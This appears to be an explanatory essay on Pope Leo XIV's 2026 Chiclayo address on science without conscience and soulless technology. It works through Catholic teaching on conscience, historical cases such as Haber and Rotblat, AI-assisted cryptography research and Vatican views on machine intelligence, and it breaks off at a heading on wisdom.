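# Pope Leo XIV's warning in Peru against technology without a soul and science without a conscience

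## What the pope said in Chiclayo, and where

On the evening of 13 November 2026, Pope Leo XIV spoke to students and staff of the Universidad Católica Santo Toribio de Mogrovejo (USAT), the Catholic university in Chiclayo, northern Peru. He told them that "science without a conscience ruins everyone's life" and that technology without a soul does not truly improve life. He criticised transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death, and said that scientific progress must not become a privilege of millionaires seeking immortality. Much of the rest of the address was about the purpose of a Catholic university.

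### The visit and the audience

Leo was in the second week of a journey through Uruguay, Argentina and Peru that ran from 6 to 17 November. He had said Mass in Chiclayo earlier in the day and then met bishops, priests, seminarians and lay leaders at the city's Shrine of Our Lady of Peace. *In Chiclayo, Pope calls on local clergy to reject clericalism* (Arocho Esteves, 2026), a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, quotes him telling them that lay people take part in the Church by right of baptism and that this "is not a concession". He went to the university last, for a meeting that the calendar in the Holy See's *Apostolic Journey to Peru* (2026) lists for 5:45 p.m. local time.

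He was returning to an institution he used to oversee. As Robert Francis Prevost, he was bishop of Chiclayo from 2015 to 2023, which also made him Grand Chancellor of USAT, the Church authority over the university. He held that office for almost eight years, according to Lejtman (2026) in *León XIV criticó la tecnología como “privilegio para millonarios”*, published by the Argentine news site Infobae. He seems to have used the post to teach as well as to preside, since USAT's *Leo XIV in the university* (2025) collects his speeches, homilies and writings from those years. In its summary of the book, the university emphasizes his Augustinian spirituality (he belongs to the Augustinian order) and a view of education that joins faith, science and culture. USAT (2025) published an English edition that December, seven months after his election.

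In his first words from the balcony of St Peter's on 8 May 2025, the day his papacy began, Leo greeted "mi querida diócesis de Chiclayo" (my dear diocese of Chiclayo) and recalled how its faithful people had stood by their bishop (Opus Dei, 2025). He had been that bishop, so many people in the November audience had met him, and some of the warmth of the evening had little to do with technology.

About six thousand people came, according to PCH24.pl's *Leon XIV* (2026), a Polish report that credits the Catholic agency KAI. Panamericana Televisión's *Papa León XIV se reencontró con la comunidad universitaria de Chiclayo* (2026) reports only "thousands" of young people, teachers and academic authorities. The audience included USAT students and lecturers, representatives of other universities, civil authorities, clergy and bishops. There was singing, and PCH24.pl reports that the crowd repeatedly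 interrupted with shouts that Chiclayo was with its friend Leo.

Bishop Edinson Farfán, who now leads the diocese, welcomed Leo. He cited *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's encyclical of May 2026, as a call to put the human person back at the centre, and added that knowledge gains its real meaning when it serves people, truth and the common good. Leo also listened to student testimonies and to the rector, Patricia Campos, according to *León XIV pide en Chiclayo que la ciencia sea útil* (2026) from Crónica Viva, the news site of Peru's national association of journalists. After the meeting, Leo had a private dinner with the priests of the diocese at a school named after the same saint as the university.

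### The address in outline

In the official English text, *Apostolic Journey to Peru* (2026), Leo XIV begins by thanking God for his years as a missionary in Peru. He then thanks the university, because his time as Grand Chancellor helped him to see that authority is a form of service, that governing requires listening, and that education is "a noble act of hope".

He turns next to the university's patron, Saint Turibius of Mogrovejo, a Spanish jurist who became the second archbishop of Lima in the late sixteenth century. (Lejtman calls him the first, but that was Jerónimo de Loayza.) Leo asks that the faith Turibius preached and the knowledge he taught remain the "compass" for research at USAT.

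Leo then turns from the patron to the purpose of a university. He cites *Ex Corde Ecclesiae*, John Paul II's 1990 document on what a Catholic university is, for the idea that the search for truth there becomes an act of love and service. An academic education is therefore to be judged by whether it makes students wise, honest and mature. Leo wants the university to be "a training ground for talent and a laboratory of meaning", where intelligence serves truth and does not bow to usefulness. The truth he means is Christ, or Truth with a capital letter. Someone who does not share that belief can still accept much of what follows, but Leo bases on it both his claim that faith and reason have something to offer each other and his case for resisting the temptation to turn out only skilled labour for a competitive market.

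Leo's remarks on science and technology follow from that point about labour. Progress that ignores justice and the dignity of workers, he says, becomes "a mechanism of oppression and exclusion". This is why, in his view, a Catholic university must keep telling politicians and the wider public that science without a conscience harms everyone. Readers can easily miss the link to the treatment of workers when the sentence about science is quoted alone.

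Leo introduces the companion sentence, about technology without a soul, with "In the same way". His remedy is a humanistic and Christian education, which he thinks maintains people's ability to form lasting bonds, so that they can get through the digital age with more than "mere connection". He adds that technology is not always neutral, because it sometimes carries the interests and ambitions of the people who design and control it. He asks his listeners to study it "with a clear mind and a pure heart".

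He then says the worst danger is submission to the technocratic paradigm, the popes' name for a way of thinking that reduces reality to material data and treats efficiency as the highest value. Leo asks professors and students to resist it by thinking critically and looking for a wisdom that "neither machines nor computer programs can possess". He says technological progress will serve people's full development only if they do this.

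Leo then returns to Turibius as the man who defended indigenous peoples, learned their languages and wrote a catechism for them. Chiclayo is the capital of Lambayeque, a dry region. Drawing on the saint's travels, Leo says in Crónica Viva's quotation that today's deserts are not only the region's arid stretches but also "los nuevos analfabetismos morales y civiles", the new moral and civic illiteracies, which shut out the poor. He says a university should therefore use scientific innovation to narrow social distances and heal society's wounds.

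The passage on transhumanism also covers posthumanism, a family of views that look beyond humans, either to successors of our species or to a world in which humans are not central. *Educación y ciencia éticas y solidarias plantea León XIV en Perú* (Robles Sosa, 2026), a report for the Cuban agency Prensa Latina, quotes Leo describing both as ideological currents that expect technology to eliminate illness, pain, ageing and death sooner or later. Leo calls the optimised human being an illusion that someone is selling. He contrasts it with Christian anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is, and says that a limit is the condition of human greatness, not a factory defect. He argues that people who recognise their own fragility open themselves to solidarity and to God, while the myth of self-sufficiency leads to selfishness and to discarding the weak. The line about millionaires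 comes from this part of the address.

Leo ends the address with appeals to the teachers and students in front of him. INFOVATICANA, a Spanish Catholic news site, gives the fullest account of these in *León XIV advierte en la universidad de Chiclayo* (2026). He asks teachers to be consistent witnesses and "free thinkers" who put truth before opinion, and to turn their scientific competence into works of justice, especially for the poorest and for the care of creation. He asks students to live the opportunities of their time in the light of faith, which he calls a torch in confusion and darkness. He tells them that prayer and study both transform the mind until they change a life. He closes by entrusting the university's work to Mary under her title *Sedes Sapientiae*, Seat of Wisdom.

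### Language and translation

Leo spoke in Spanish, and the Holy See offers the address in eight languages. The versions differ in places, and a few of the differences matter for the argument.

The largest difference is that the English text says "not always neutral", while the Italian text, Leone XIV's *Viaggio Apostolico in Perù* (2026), says "mai neutra" (never neutral). Robles Sosa's report of the Spanish matches the English. Crónica Viva's quotation of the warning about the technocratic paradigm does too. Its "el riesgo más letal" matches the English "most deadly risk", where the Italian has the milder "più insidioso" (most insidious).

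The English version is not always the closer one. It has progress turning into a mechanism of oppression and "exclusion", where the Spanish has "descarte" and the Italian "scarto", which both mean discarding or throwing away. The word is loaded in recent Catholic teaching. Leo's predecessor Francis often used it to describe a "throwaway culture" that treats people as waste, and a Spanish-speaking Catholic would recognize it immediately. The English also uses "technology" for two different Spanish words. The pope used "la técnica", which covers technique and technical skill as well as devices, for what lacks a soul, and "la tecnología" for what is not always neutral.

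None of this changes the speech's general meaning, but the Spanish wording is the right starting point for holding Leo to an exact claim or refuting one.

Arocho Esteves reported for OSV News that Leo had dealt that afternoon with "the pitfalls of artificial intelligence", which is a loose description. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the official English text from the opening thanks to the return of Turibius, or in the sentences on transhumanism that the press quoted. Leo's vocabulary there is broader and slightly old-fashioned: the digital age, machines, computer programs, cybernetics, biotechnology. Still, the bishop had just reminded the room of the encyclical, and a remark made in 2026 about the wisdom that computer programs cannot have is hard to interpret as being about anything but AI. AI was probably one of the things Leo had in mind, though his claims apply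 to technology in general.

### How much weight a speech carries, and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Catholics owe some papal statements more deference than others. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter that a pope usually addresses to the whole Church, and sometimes to everyone else too. It is among the most authoritative documents a pope ordinarily writes, though popes very rarely use one to define a doctrine as infallible. A speech to a university carries far less authority. The Second Vatican Council, in its 1964 constitution on the Church, told Catholics to judge what a pope intends by the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a teaching and how he words it.

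The Chiclayo address scores poorly on the first of those tests. It does better on repetition, because Leo had already raised the same concerns at length in his encyclical, a more formal kind of document. The speech is therefore best read as an application of the encyclical to one university, and the encyclical is the natural place to look when a phrase in the speech seems ambiguous. Rank within the Church does not determine whether a claim about technology or medicine is true. Several of Leo's claims are partly factual, and those have to be judged by the evidence.

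*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is the first encyclical on artificial intelligence. Leo dated it 15 May 2026 and presented it on 25 May. The 15 May date appears deliberate, since it is the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour, with which modern Catholic social teaching begins. Two days after his election, the present pope told the cardinals that he had chosen his name because Leo XIII had addressed the social question of the first great industrial revolution, and that the Church now had to respond to another one and to developments in AI. His sentence in Chiclayo about the dignity of workers comes from the same line of thought.

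The encyclical is broader than its reputation as "the AI encyclical" suggests. UANDES's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), the text of a talk at the Universidad de los Andes in Chile, describes AI as one of the encyclical's central themes, within an invitation to consider present-day challenges in light of Catholic social doctrine as a whole. Leo therefore revisits the foundations of that doctrine, including human dignity and the common good. He starts with what a human being is and what people owe each other, then judges the technology by that.

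The main claim, as Bishop Farfán summarised it to the audience at USAT, is that the human person, with his or her dignity and vocation, belongs at the centre. Leo makes this seemingly uncontroversial claim specific by rejecting other views. In Chiclayo, these included treating efficiency as the supreme value, education as the production of a workforce, and the body as a product with defects. Crónica Viva also presented the speech's main warnings as in line with the encyclical.

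Chiclayo was also one of several occasions in 2026 when Leo spoke about technology in person. He spoke at Sapienza University, a large public university in Rome, on 14 May, the day before the date on the encyclical. He addressed UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on 25 September, and the International Astronautical Federation, which brings together space agencies, companies and researchers, on 21 November, eight days after Chiclayo. USAT, by contrast, is a Catholic institution that he had governed, which helps explain why he could move so quickly there from Christ to market pressure to computer programs without defending each step.

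### What the press picked out

News outlets emphasized quite different parts of the speech. *Papa León XIV cuestiona el transhumanismo ante estudiantes de la USAT* (Saldarriaga Valverde, 2026), from the Peruvian channel América TV, led with transhumanism. INFOVATICANA focused on the line about limits and factory defects. *Papa León XIV a jóvenes de Chiclayo* (2026), from the Peruvian newspaper Correo, focused on the wisdom that machines cannot have, and *Il Papa* (2026), from the Italian site InfoOggi, on the new deserts that exclude the poor.

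Others hardly treated it as a speech about technology. Crónica Viva's headline was that science should be useful to the poor, and PCH24.pl's was that a university should serve truth and the common good. Robles Sosa's headline was about ethical education and science with a sense of solidarity. The headline of *Peru*, from the British Catholic news service ICN, was about encouraging Church leaders and academics to work in the light of faith. These headlines are duller but arguably closer to Leo's overall emphasis, since the university is his subject from the first paragraph to the closing prayer.

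Leo's remark about millionaires got the most attention in the secular press, which also distorted it. According to Lejtman's headline, Leo criticised technology as a privilege for millionaires. In the actual sentence, he calls scientific progress an excellent fruit of human intelligence and refuses, for that reason, to see it confused with such a privilege. The summary in *Papa León XIV en Chiclayo frente a jóvenes universitarios* (2026), from the Lima daily El Comercio, is less accurate still. It has him warning that technology could reserve immortality for millionaires, which implies that technology could make people immortal. Leo never conceded that to the transhumanists and said only that millionaires seek immortality.

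El Comercio, though, chose the sentence about science and conscience for its headline. So did O’Connell (2026) in *Pope Leo at Catholic university in Peru*, for the Jesuit magazine *America*.

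## Science without a conscience

The sentence in El Comercio's headline, "La ciencia sin conciencia arruina la vida de todos", reworks a line by François Rabelais, the sixteenth-century French monk, physician and comic novelist. In *Pantagruel* (1532), he wrote that "science sans conscience n'est que ruine de l'âme" ("science without conscience is only ruin of the soul"). Leo did not name Rabelais. The line has long been a proverb in French, and the pun on "science" and "conscience" works just as well in Spanish.

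### Gargantua's letter

Rabelais put the line in a letter from the giant Gargantua to his son Pantagruel, a student in Paris. The letter reads as serious in a mostly bawdy novel, though scholars have argued over how much of it is parody. Gargantua is delighted with the age he lives in. In Paul Brians's translation, *Letter from Gargantua to his son Pantagruel* (2016), Gargantua remembers his youth as dark and claims that today's robbers and hangmen are more learned than the preachers he grew up with. He credits God with the printing press and blames the devil for guns.

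Gargantua then sets his son Pantagruel an enormous course of study. In the version that the Centre universitaire de Mila, in Algeria, uses for teaching, Pantagruel is to learn every herb and metal, read the Greek, Arabic and Latin physicians, dissect bodies often, and study the Bible in Greek and Hebrew. Gargantua wants him to become "un abîme de science", an abyss of knowledge. "Science" here means all learning, including languages and scripture, so Thomas Urquhart's seventeenth-century English translation, which Quotewise reproduces, uses the phrase "knowledge without conscience".

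The warning comes at the end of this programme. In the French text from the schoolbook publisher Hatier, Gargantua cites Solomon for the idea that wisdom does not enter a wicked soul, adds the line about conscience, and concludes that his son Pantagruel must serve, love and fear God. The idea about the wicked soul comes from the biblical Book of Wisdom, but the line about conscience does not. Gargantua also tells Pantagruel to love his neighbours and be useful to them, but the ruin he warns of is the scholar's own, since a student who knew everything and had no conscience would be lost even if he never hurt anyone.

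### From the soul to everyone's life

Rabelais's line is about harm to the person who has the knowledge. Leo extends that harm to everyone else, which turns a maxim about character into a claim about society. His version is partly a prediction, so evidence can count against it. No amount of useful science done by bad people could refute Rabelais's line, because it does not depend on what learned people go on to do.

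Leo was not the first in the Vatican to make this kind of change. The closest earlier version is in the *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), or *Donum Vitae*, which the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, issued with John Paul II's approval: "science without conscience can only lead to man's ruin". Leo went one step further than *Donum Vitae*, which had already replaced the soul with "man".

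Earlier popes had also used the idea in speeches. Benedict XVI, who as Cardinal Ratzinger had signed the 1987 instruction, quoted Rabelais by name at the Institut de France in Paris in September 2008. John Paul II expressed a similar idea in 1980, when he told UNESCO that the cause of humanity would benefit "if science forms an alliance with conscience", in the English text published by INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science. Leo had raised the subject earlier that year. In April he spoke at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, a stop listed in the Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2026). ASEACCU, an association of Catholic universities in Asia, quotes him saying there that no society can flourish without "upright consciences, formed in the truth". At Sapienza in May, according to Exaudi's *We are a desire, not an algorithm!*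 (2026), he asked what the point was of training a professional who does not cultivate conscience.

The 1987 instruction shows that it is easier to agree that science needs a conscience than to agree on what conscience requires. It dealt with embryo research and assisted reproduction, and in it the Congregation rejected in vitro fertilisation, even for married couples using their own eggs and sperm. Many doctors would accept the principle but say that their conscience obliges them to help infertile couples.

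### What Catholics mean by conscience

*Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world, gives the best-known Catholic account of conscience. Its sixteenth paragraph calls conscience a person's "most secret core and sanctuary", where he is alone with God and finds a law that he did not write for himself. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992), the official summary of Catholic teaching, defines conscience more plainly as "a judgment of reason" by which a person recognises the moral quality of an act he is about to do, is doing or has done. An atheist could accept the Catechism's definition almost unchanged, but not the council's.

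Both accounts accept that conscience can be wrong. The bishops wrote that a person who errs through unavoidable ignorance keeps his dignity, but they did not extend this to someone who takes little trouble to find out what is true and good. The Catechism requires people to educate their conscience as well as obey its certain judgement, so believing that an act was right is not a complete defence.

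Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose ideas underlie much of this, described conscience as the application of knowledge to an act. Rabelais's pun on "science" and "conscience" therefore has some basis, because a conscience needs facts to work on. A chemist who does not bother to learn what a compound does to people's lungs has failed morally as well as professionally.

Conscience in this sense is different from law, which is public, applies to everyone and comes with penalties. The two can conflict, and the Catechism tells citizens to disobey a law that commands something immoral. Research ethics rules, such as the requirement to get a patient's informed consent, are closer to law. A researcher can follow all of them while doing work he believes he should not do. Conscience also differs from public opinion, since a majority can be comfortable with a practice that one person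 rightly refuses to take part in.

The popes have not treated conscience as a substitute for institutions, however. In *Discours du Pape Jean-Paul II aux participants au symposium*, John Paul II (1991) noted that several countries had recently set up national ethics committees. He took this as a sign that politicians recognised how serious the stakes were at a time when people no longer shared basic moral convictions. He then asked the scientists at the symposium to help moral conscience develop, which he evidently thought the committees could not do alone.

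### The argument behind the slogan

In Chiclayo, Leo does not argue for the sentence, but earlier Vatican texts do. They argue that knowledge gives people power over others but not the moral judgement to use it. People need to get that judgement from another source, and without it others get hurt.

The claim that knowledge alone cannot show how it should be used recurs. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith held that science and technology cannot by themselves show the meaning of human progress, and that technical efficiency is no guide either. In a 2012 address to doctors and medical students in Rome, Benedict XVI discussed how the experimental sciences had changed people's view of the world. He described humanity today as "rich in means, but not in aims", according to Catholic Online. The UANDES talk on Leo's encyclical uses Augustine's image of two cities built by two loves to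 argue that the same human abilities can build a just city or a structure of domination, depending partly on the builders' purpose and love.

Knowledge gives power over others more often than its holders usually expect. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. The atomic bomb came five years later, and number theory became the basis of widely used encryption in the 1970s. But Hardy's mistake is also a problem for the argument, because number theorists of the 1930s could not have consulted their consciences about encryption when they had no idea their work would lead to it.

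The last step is the weakest. Even if people without moral judgement may do harm, it does not follow that science without conscience ruins everyone's life. A chemist who cares only about money may well invent a good drug, because sick people pay for drugs that work. Leo's sentence is therefore false if taken literally. It is plausible as a claim about risk, and becomes more plausible as the power involved grows, since a careless virologist could conceivably harm a continent rather than just the town a careless pharmacist can harm.

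### Does conscience belong inside science?

Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the classic case for keeping values out of science in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he delivered in Munich in 1917. He argued that people can use science to learn which means will achieve an end, what the side effects will be, and what their own position commits them to, but not to decide which end to choose. Doctors, for example, assume that life is worth preserving, but medicine has no method for finding out whether it is. Weber also thought professors who preach politics from the lectern take advantage of students who cannot answer back.

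Philosophers call a later version of this view the value-free ideal. It allows moral values to influence which questions scientists study, how they treat their subjects and what people do with the results, but not the judgement of whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

Weber agrees with the popes on the central point that knowledge does not determine how it should be used, though people sometimes present him as an opponent of those who want more conscience in science. The popes also share much of his concern for objectivity. John Paul II (1983), in *Science in the Service of Peace*, said that only the unbiased pursuit of truth lets science defend its freedom against "manipulation by ideologies or powers". This is compatible with the Congregation's view that it is "illusory" to call research morally neutral, provided that the moral questions concern which experiments to run and how to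 use the findings, not what the data show.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, does not think the line can be that clean. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and a later book, she argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so scientists must decide how much is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a toxicologist has to report whether a chemical causes cancer. If she calls a safe chemical dangerous, industry and consumers are burdened needlessly (harm A). If she calls a dangerous one safe, people fall ill (harm B). If *p* is the probability that the chemical is dangerous, the warning is the better choice when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × A, or equivalently when *p* is above A / (A + B). If the two errors are equally bad, she should warn at anything over 50%. If missing a carcinogen is nine times worse, she should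 warn at anything over 10%. She can use toxicology to estimate *p*, but she needs more than toxicology to compare A with B.

In 1956, Richard Jeffrey had given the standard reply to an earlier version of this argument, which is that scientists should just report the probability and leave the decision to politicians and the public. This works when only the probability is uncertain. Douglas answers that judgement enters much earlier. In one of her examples, rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and different pathologists who later examined the same liver slides counted different numbers of tumours. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline cases before there was any probability to report.

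Her position seems right to methodologists who work on regulation. She lets values set the amount of evidence a scientist demands, but never lets them count as evidence. A toxicologist's dislike of a manufacturer, for example, is not evidence that its chemical is dangerous. Benedict XVI said something similar in pastoral language, in an address that the University of Navarra includes in a collection of papal speeches to scientists. He asked scientists to avoid both of the toxicologist's errors: alarming predictions that the data do not support, and "a silence, born of fear" about real problems.

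If Douglas is right, conscience matters earlier than the popes' argument suggests, during the research as well as when someone uses the results. Each scientist's private sense of what is tolerable could then shape public policy without anyone noticing. Being open about borderline decisions helps because others can redo the analysis with different thresholds.

### Rules or consciences?

A more practical objection is that scientists need moral judgement, but private conscience may not be the right source for it. Consciences differ, career pressures and patriotism can sway them, and a scientist who refuses a job can usually be replaced. Laws, inspections and review boards apply to all researchers, whether or not they are scrupulous. On this view, telling researchers to have a conscience doesn't remove the need for outside regulation.

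The record gives some support to both sides. In 1931 the German government issued guidelines that required consent for experiments on people, but they did not stop the medical experiments in Nazi concentration camps. These good rules failed because the people and the state around them had gone wrong. At UNESCO, John Paul II referred to the scientists tried after the Second World War and said that Socrates, who held that knowledge is virtue, would have had to "climb down from his certainty" in the face of such experience.

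In the Tuskegee study, officials and doctors of the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became standard. Many of the doctors apparently felt no guilt. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, complained internally in 1966 and 1968, but his superiors continued the study. He then gave the story to the press, which published it in 1972. The study ended, and two years later Congress passed a law that led to mandatory review boards for research on people.

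Acting on his conscience, Buxtun achieved very little for six years, until newspapers and legislators took over. But the review boards exist partly because he persisted. Institutions probably prevent more harm day to day than individuals like Buxtun, since they do not depend on having such a person in every office. They still need people like him when the rules miss a case or the institution itself is the problem. Leo's sentence fits this better than its critics might expect, because he wants universities to address it to the public and politicians as well as scientists.

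### Fritz Haber

The German chemist Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air and demonstrated it in 1909. Industrial production began in 1913. Ammonia is the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser, and *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that fertiliser made this way was feeding about 48% of the world's people. Ammonia is also used to make explosives, and it helped Germany to go on fighting after the British blockade cut off its supply of nitrates from Chile.

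Haber also led Germany's work on poison gas. He went to the front at Ypres in Belgium to oversee the first large attack, on 22 April 1915, when German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the French lines. The chemist Otto Hahn later recalled objecting that gas would violate the Hague Convention. Hahn joined the gas unit after Haber answered that the French had used gas first and that it would save lives by ending the war sooner.

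Haber had reasons for using gas and seems to have believed them, so "without a conscience" does not quite describe him. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane also thought gas no worse than shells, and in 1925 he defended it as comparatively humane. On the Catholic account, Haber's conscience was in error, and probably culpably so. Governments had already agreed to ban poison weapons, and a colleague had reminded him of this. The Catechism also rules out doing evil so that good may come of it, which is enough to condemn the gas if one accepts that poisoning soldiers is evil in itself and not just another way of killing them.

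Conscience is much less useful as a guide to the ammonia work. A scrupulous chemist in 1909 would also have pursued it, and rightly, since the world needed fertiliser. He would then have helped to arm Germany as well as to feed billions. Haber is also the clearest evidence against taking Leo's sentence literally, because he brought chlorine to Ypres and yet did more than almost anyone in history to keep people alive.

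### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of the weapon, but justified working on it because Hitler might get one first and only an Allied bomb could deter him from using it. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their own attempt to build a bomb.

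Rotblat's decision is a clear example of the Catechism's definition. He had judged a particular act permissible for a particular reason, and he stopped when that reason disappeared. Very few of his colleagues did the same. He thought that some stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives, and some because they feared harming their careers.

Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, it could hardly persuade anyone else. There was also a conscientious case for staying. James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit as a young man, remained on the project in Chicago and in June 1945 chaired a report that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The government did not take the advice. Rotblat knew in conscience that he could no longer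 work on the bomb, but neither he nor Franck knew how to keep it from being used.

Rotblat's later career suggests a partial answer. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. John Paul II had something like this in mind in 1980 when he appealed both to "every scientist individually" and to the international scientific community, telling them that together they were an enormous power.

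### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The third case was still unfolding in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank transfers and private messages, and had told the US government. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

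The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She therefore disagrees more with the agency's reported request than with the companies, which might restrict a finding temporarily and still disclose it carefully later.

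Conscience gives clear guidance on much of this. Someone who finds such a flaw should not sell it to criminals or use it to read other people's messages, and should make sure the people who can repair the damage know about it. These duties still apply even though a model did much of the finding. At Sapienza, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), Leo asked for vigilance so that AI systems "do not remove responsibility from human choices". In this case, people chose the research and decided who could see the results.

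It does not settle when to publish. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak systems, but only until attackers find the same flaw. How long that is likely to take is a factual question, and past cases differ. British intelligence discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept them secret, but academics in America had found them independently by 1977. IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method, by 1974 and kept quiet after consulting the National Security Agency. Outside researchers did not publish it until around 1990.

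AI probably shortens these intervals, since any laboratory with a comparable model can use it on the same problem, which favours Goldwasser's position. But an engineer at Anthropic and an official at the agency could agree on every moral principle involved and still reach opposite conclusions in good conscience because they estimate the interval differently. They would also have to settle who gets to decide when people in every country rely on the same encryption but only two companies and one government have seen the flaws.

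## Technology without a soul, and the wisdom machines are said to lack

Leo twice contrasted machines with something he thinks only people have. He said that technology without a soul does not truly improve life, and a few sentences later he urged his listeners to seek the wisdom "which neither machines nor computer programs can possess". Catholics use the word "soul" in two senses, and each remark depends on a different one, though the two sound like one thought.

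### Two senses of "soul"

People call an office block soulless, or say that a pianist has technique but no soul, when the building or the playing works but lacks care or human purpose. The Spanish that Crónica Viva quotes, "la técnica sin alma", is close to the remark about the pianist, since "técnica" also means skill. The headline of Arocho Esteves's report used "soulless tech", which English readers would also take figuratively.

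The doctrinal sense is more exact and comes from Aristotle. In *De Anima* he called the soul the form of a living body, meaning whatever makes matter a particular kind of living thing, able to grow, sense or think. On this account, plants and animals have souls too. Thomas Aquinas held that the human soul, unlike theirs, survives death because its intellect and will exceed what any bodily organ can do. The Council of Vienne taught in 1312 that the rational soul is the form of the human body, and the Catechism repeats this.

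Aristotle wrote that if an axe were a living body, its soul would be whatever makes it an axe, but an axe has no soul because it has no source of movement in itself. No technology has ever had a soul in this sense, so Leo must mean humane purpose. Otherwise he would be saying that no plough or vaccine ever truly improved anyone's life, in a speech that also praises scientific progress. His preceding sentence, about science's need for conscience, supports this reading, because that conscience belongs to scientists, and the soul that technology needs would likewise belong to the people who design, sell and use it.

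Leo had already warned in his 2025 letter on education that a Catholic school or university without vision could fall into a soulless "eficientismo", a cult of efficiency (quoted in UANDES, 2026). The French philosopher Henri Bergson similarly wrote in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932) that machines had enlarged humanity's body while its soul had stayed the same size, and that the larger body was waiting for a "supplément d'âme", some extra soul.

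The word "truly" makes it hard to tell whether the claim is true in the figurative sense. A water company that installs a village pump only to meet a quota still prevents cholera. Leo could reply that the villagers' lives have not truly improved until they also have justice and friendship, but then nothing could count against his claim. The more modest claim that better technology does not by itself make life better seems plainly right. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly but poisoned children.

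Leo's claim that machines lack wisdom depends on more than the figurative sense of "soul" as humane purpose. A charity could build a program with great care for its users, giving it soul in that sense, and Leo would still deny that the program was wise. To claim that it could never be wise, he needs the doctrinal sense of "soul", or at least some other account of what a living person has and a machine cannot have.

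### *Antiqua et Nova* on human and machine intelligence

The Vatican had already set out such an account in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two dicasteries, or departments, of the Holy See, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it in January 2025, almost four months before Leo's election. Its main point is that "intelligence" means different things when applied to AI and to humans. People call an AI system intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it produces them, whereas human intelligence is a capacity of the whole person.

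The dicasteries describe that capacity with a medieval distinction between *ratio* and *intellectus*. *Ratio* is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and supports it. A student can check every line of the proof that there are infinitely many primes and only afterwards see why there could not be a last one. Aquinas thought these were two ways one intelligence works, and the dicasteries agree. They grant AI something like *ratio*, but in a footnote they limit this to "calculative thinking" and say that human thought is creative and eludes programming.

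The dicasteries also describe human intelligence as embodied. Spirit and matter form a single nature in a person, so the body is more than a container for the mind. People learn from illness, reconciliation, and even a sunset, and what they learn becomes part of their personal history, whereas AI learns from records of people's experiences. The dicasteries add that human intelligence develops in relationships, through dialogue and love, and that it is open to truth beyond what is useful, an openness that ultimately leads to God.

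Engineers already connect AI models to robots with cameras and arms, so "lacking a physical body" is not true of every system, though nobody thinks a robot arm feels pain. A deeper problem is that, in Catholic teaching, God has no body and is supremely wise. Aquinas also thought that angels, who have no bodies either, understand more than people do. A Catholic therefore has to argue that machines lack wisdom because they lack an intellect, not simply because they lack bodies. The body matters in this argument because human intellects normally work through one.

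The dicasteries also vary in how much they rule out. They write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open the possibility that a later system could. But in another footnote they hold that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional in nature", so no level of performance could change their conclusion. Leo's phrase "can possess" fits this broader claim about future AI.

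Like the dicasteries, Leo starts *Magnifica Humanitas* from what a human being is. In his introduction to Leo XIV's *Maps of Hope* (2026), a collection of early texts on education and AI, Zlatko Skrbis reports that Leo regards the problem of AI as "not technological, but anthropological". In the education letter, as UANDES quotes it, Leo said that no algorithm could replace what makes education human, and listed poetry, irony, love, art, imagination and the joy of discovery. The list mixes things a program can produce, such as a passable poem or an ironic remark, with love and joy, which someone has to feel.

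### What wisdom is

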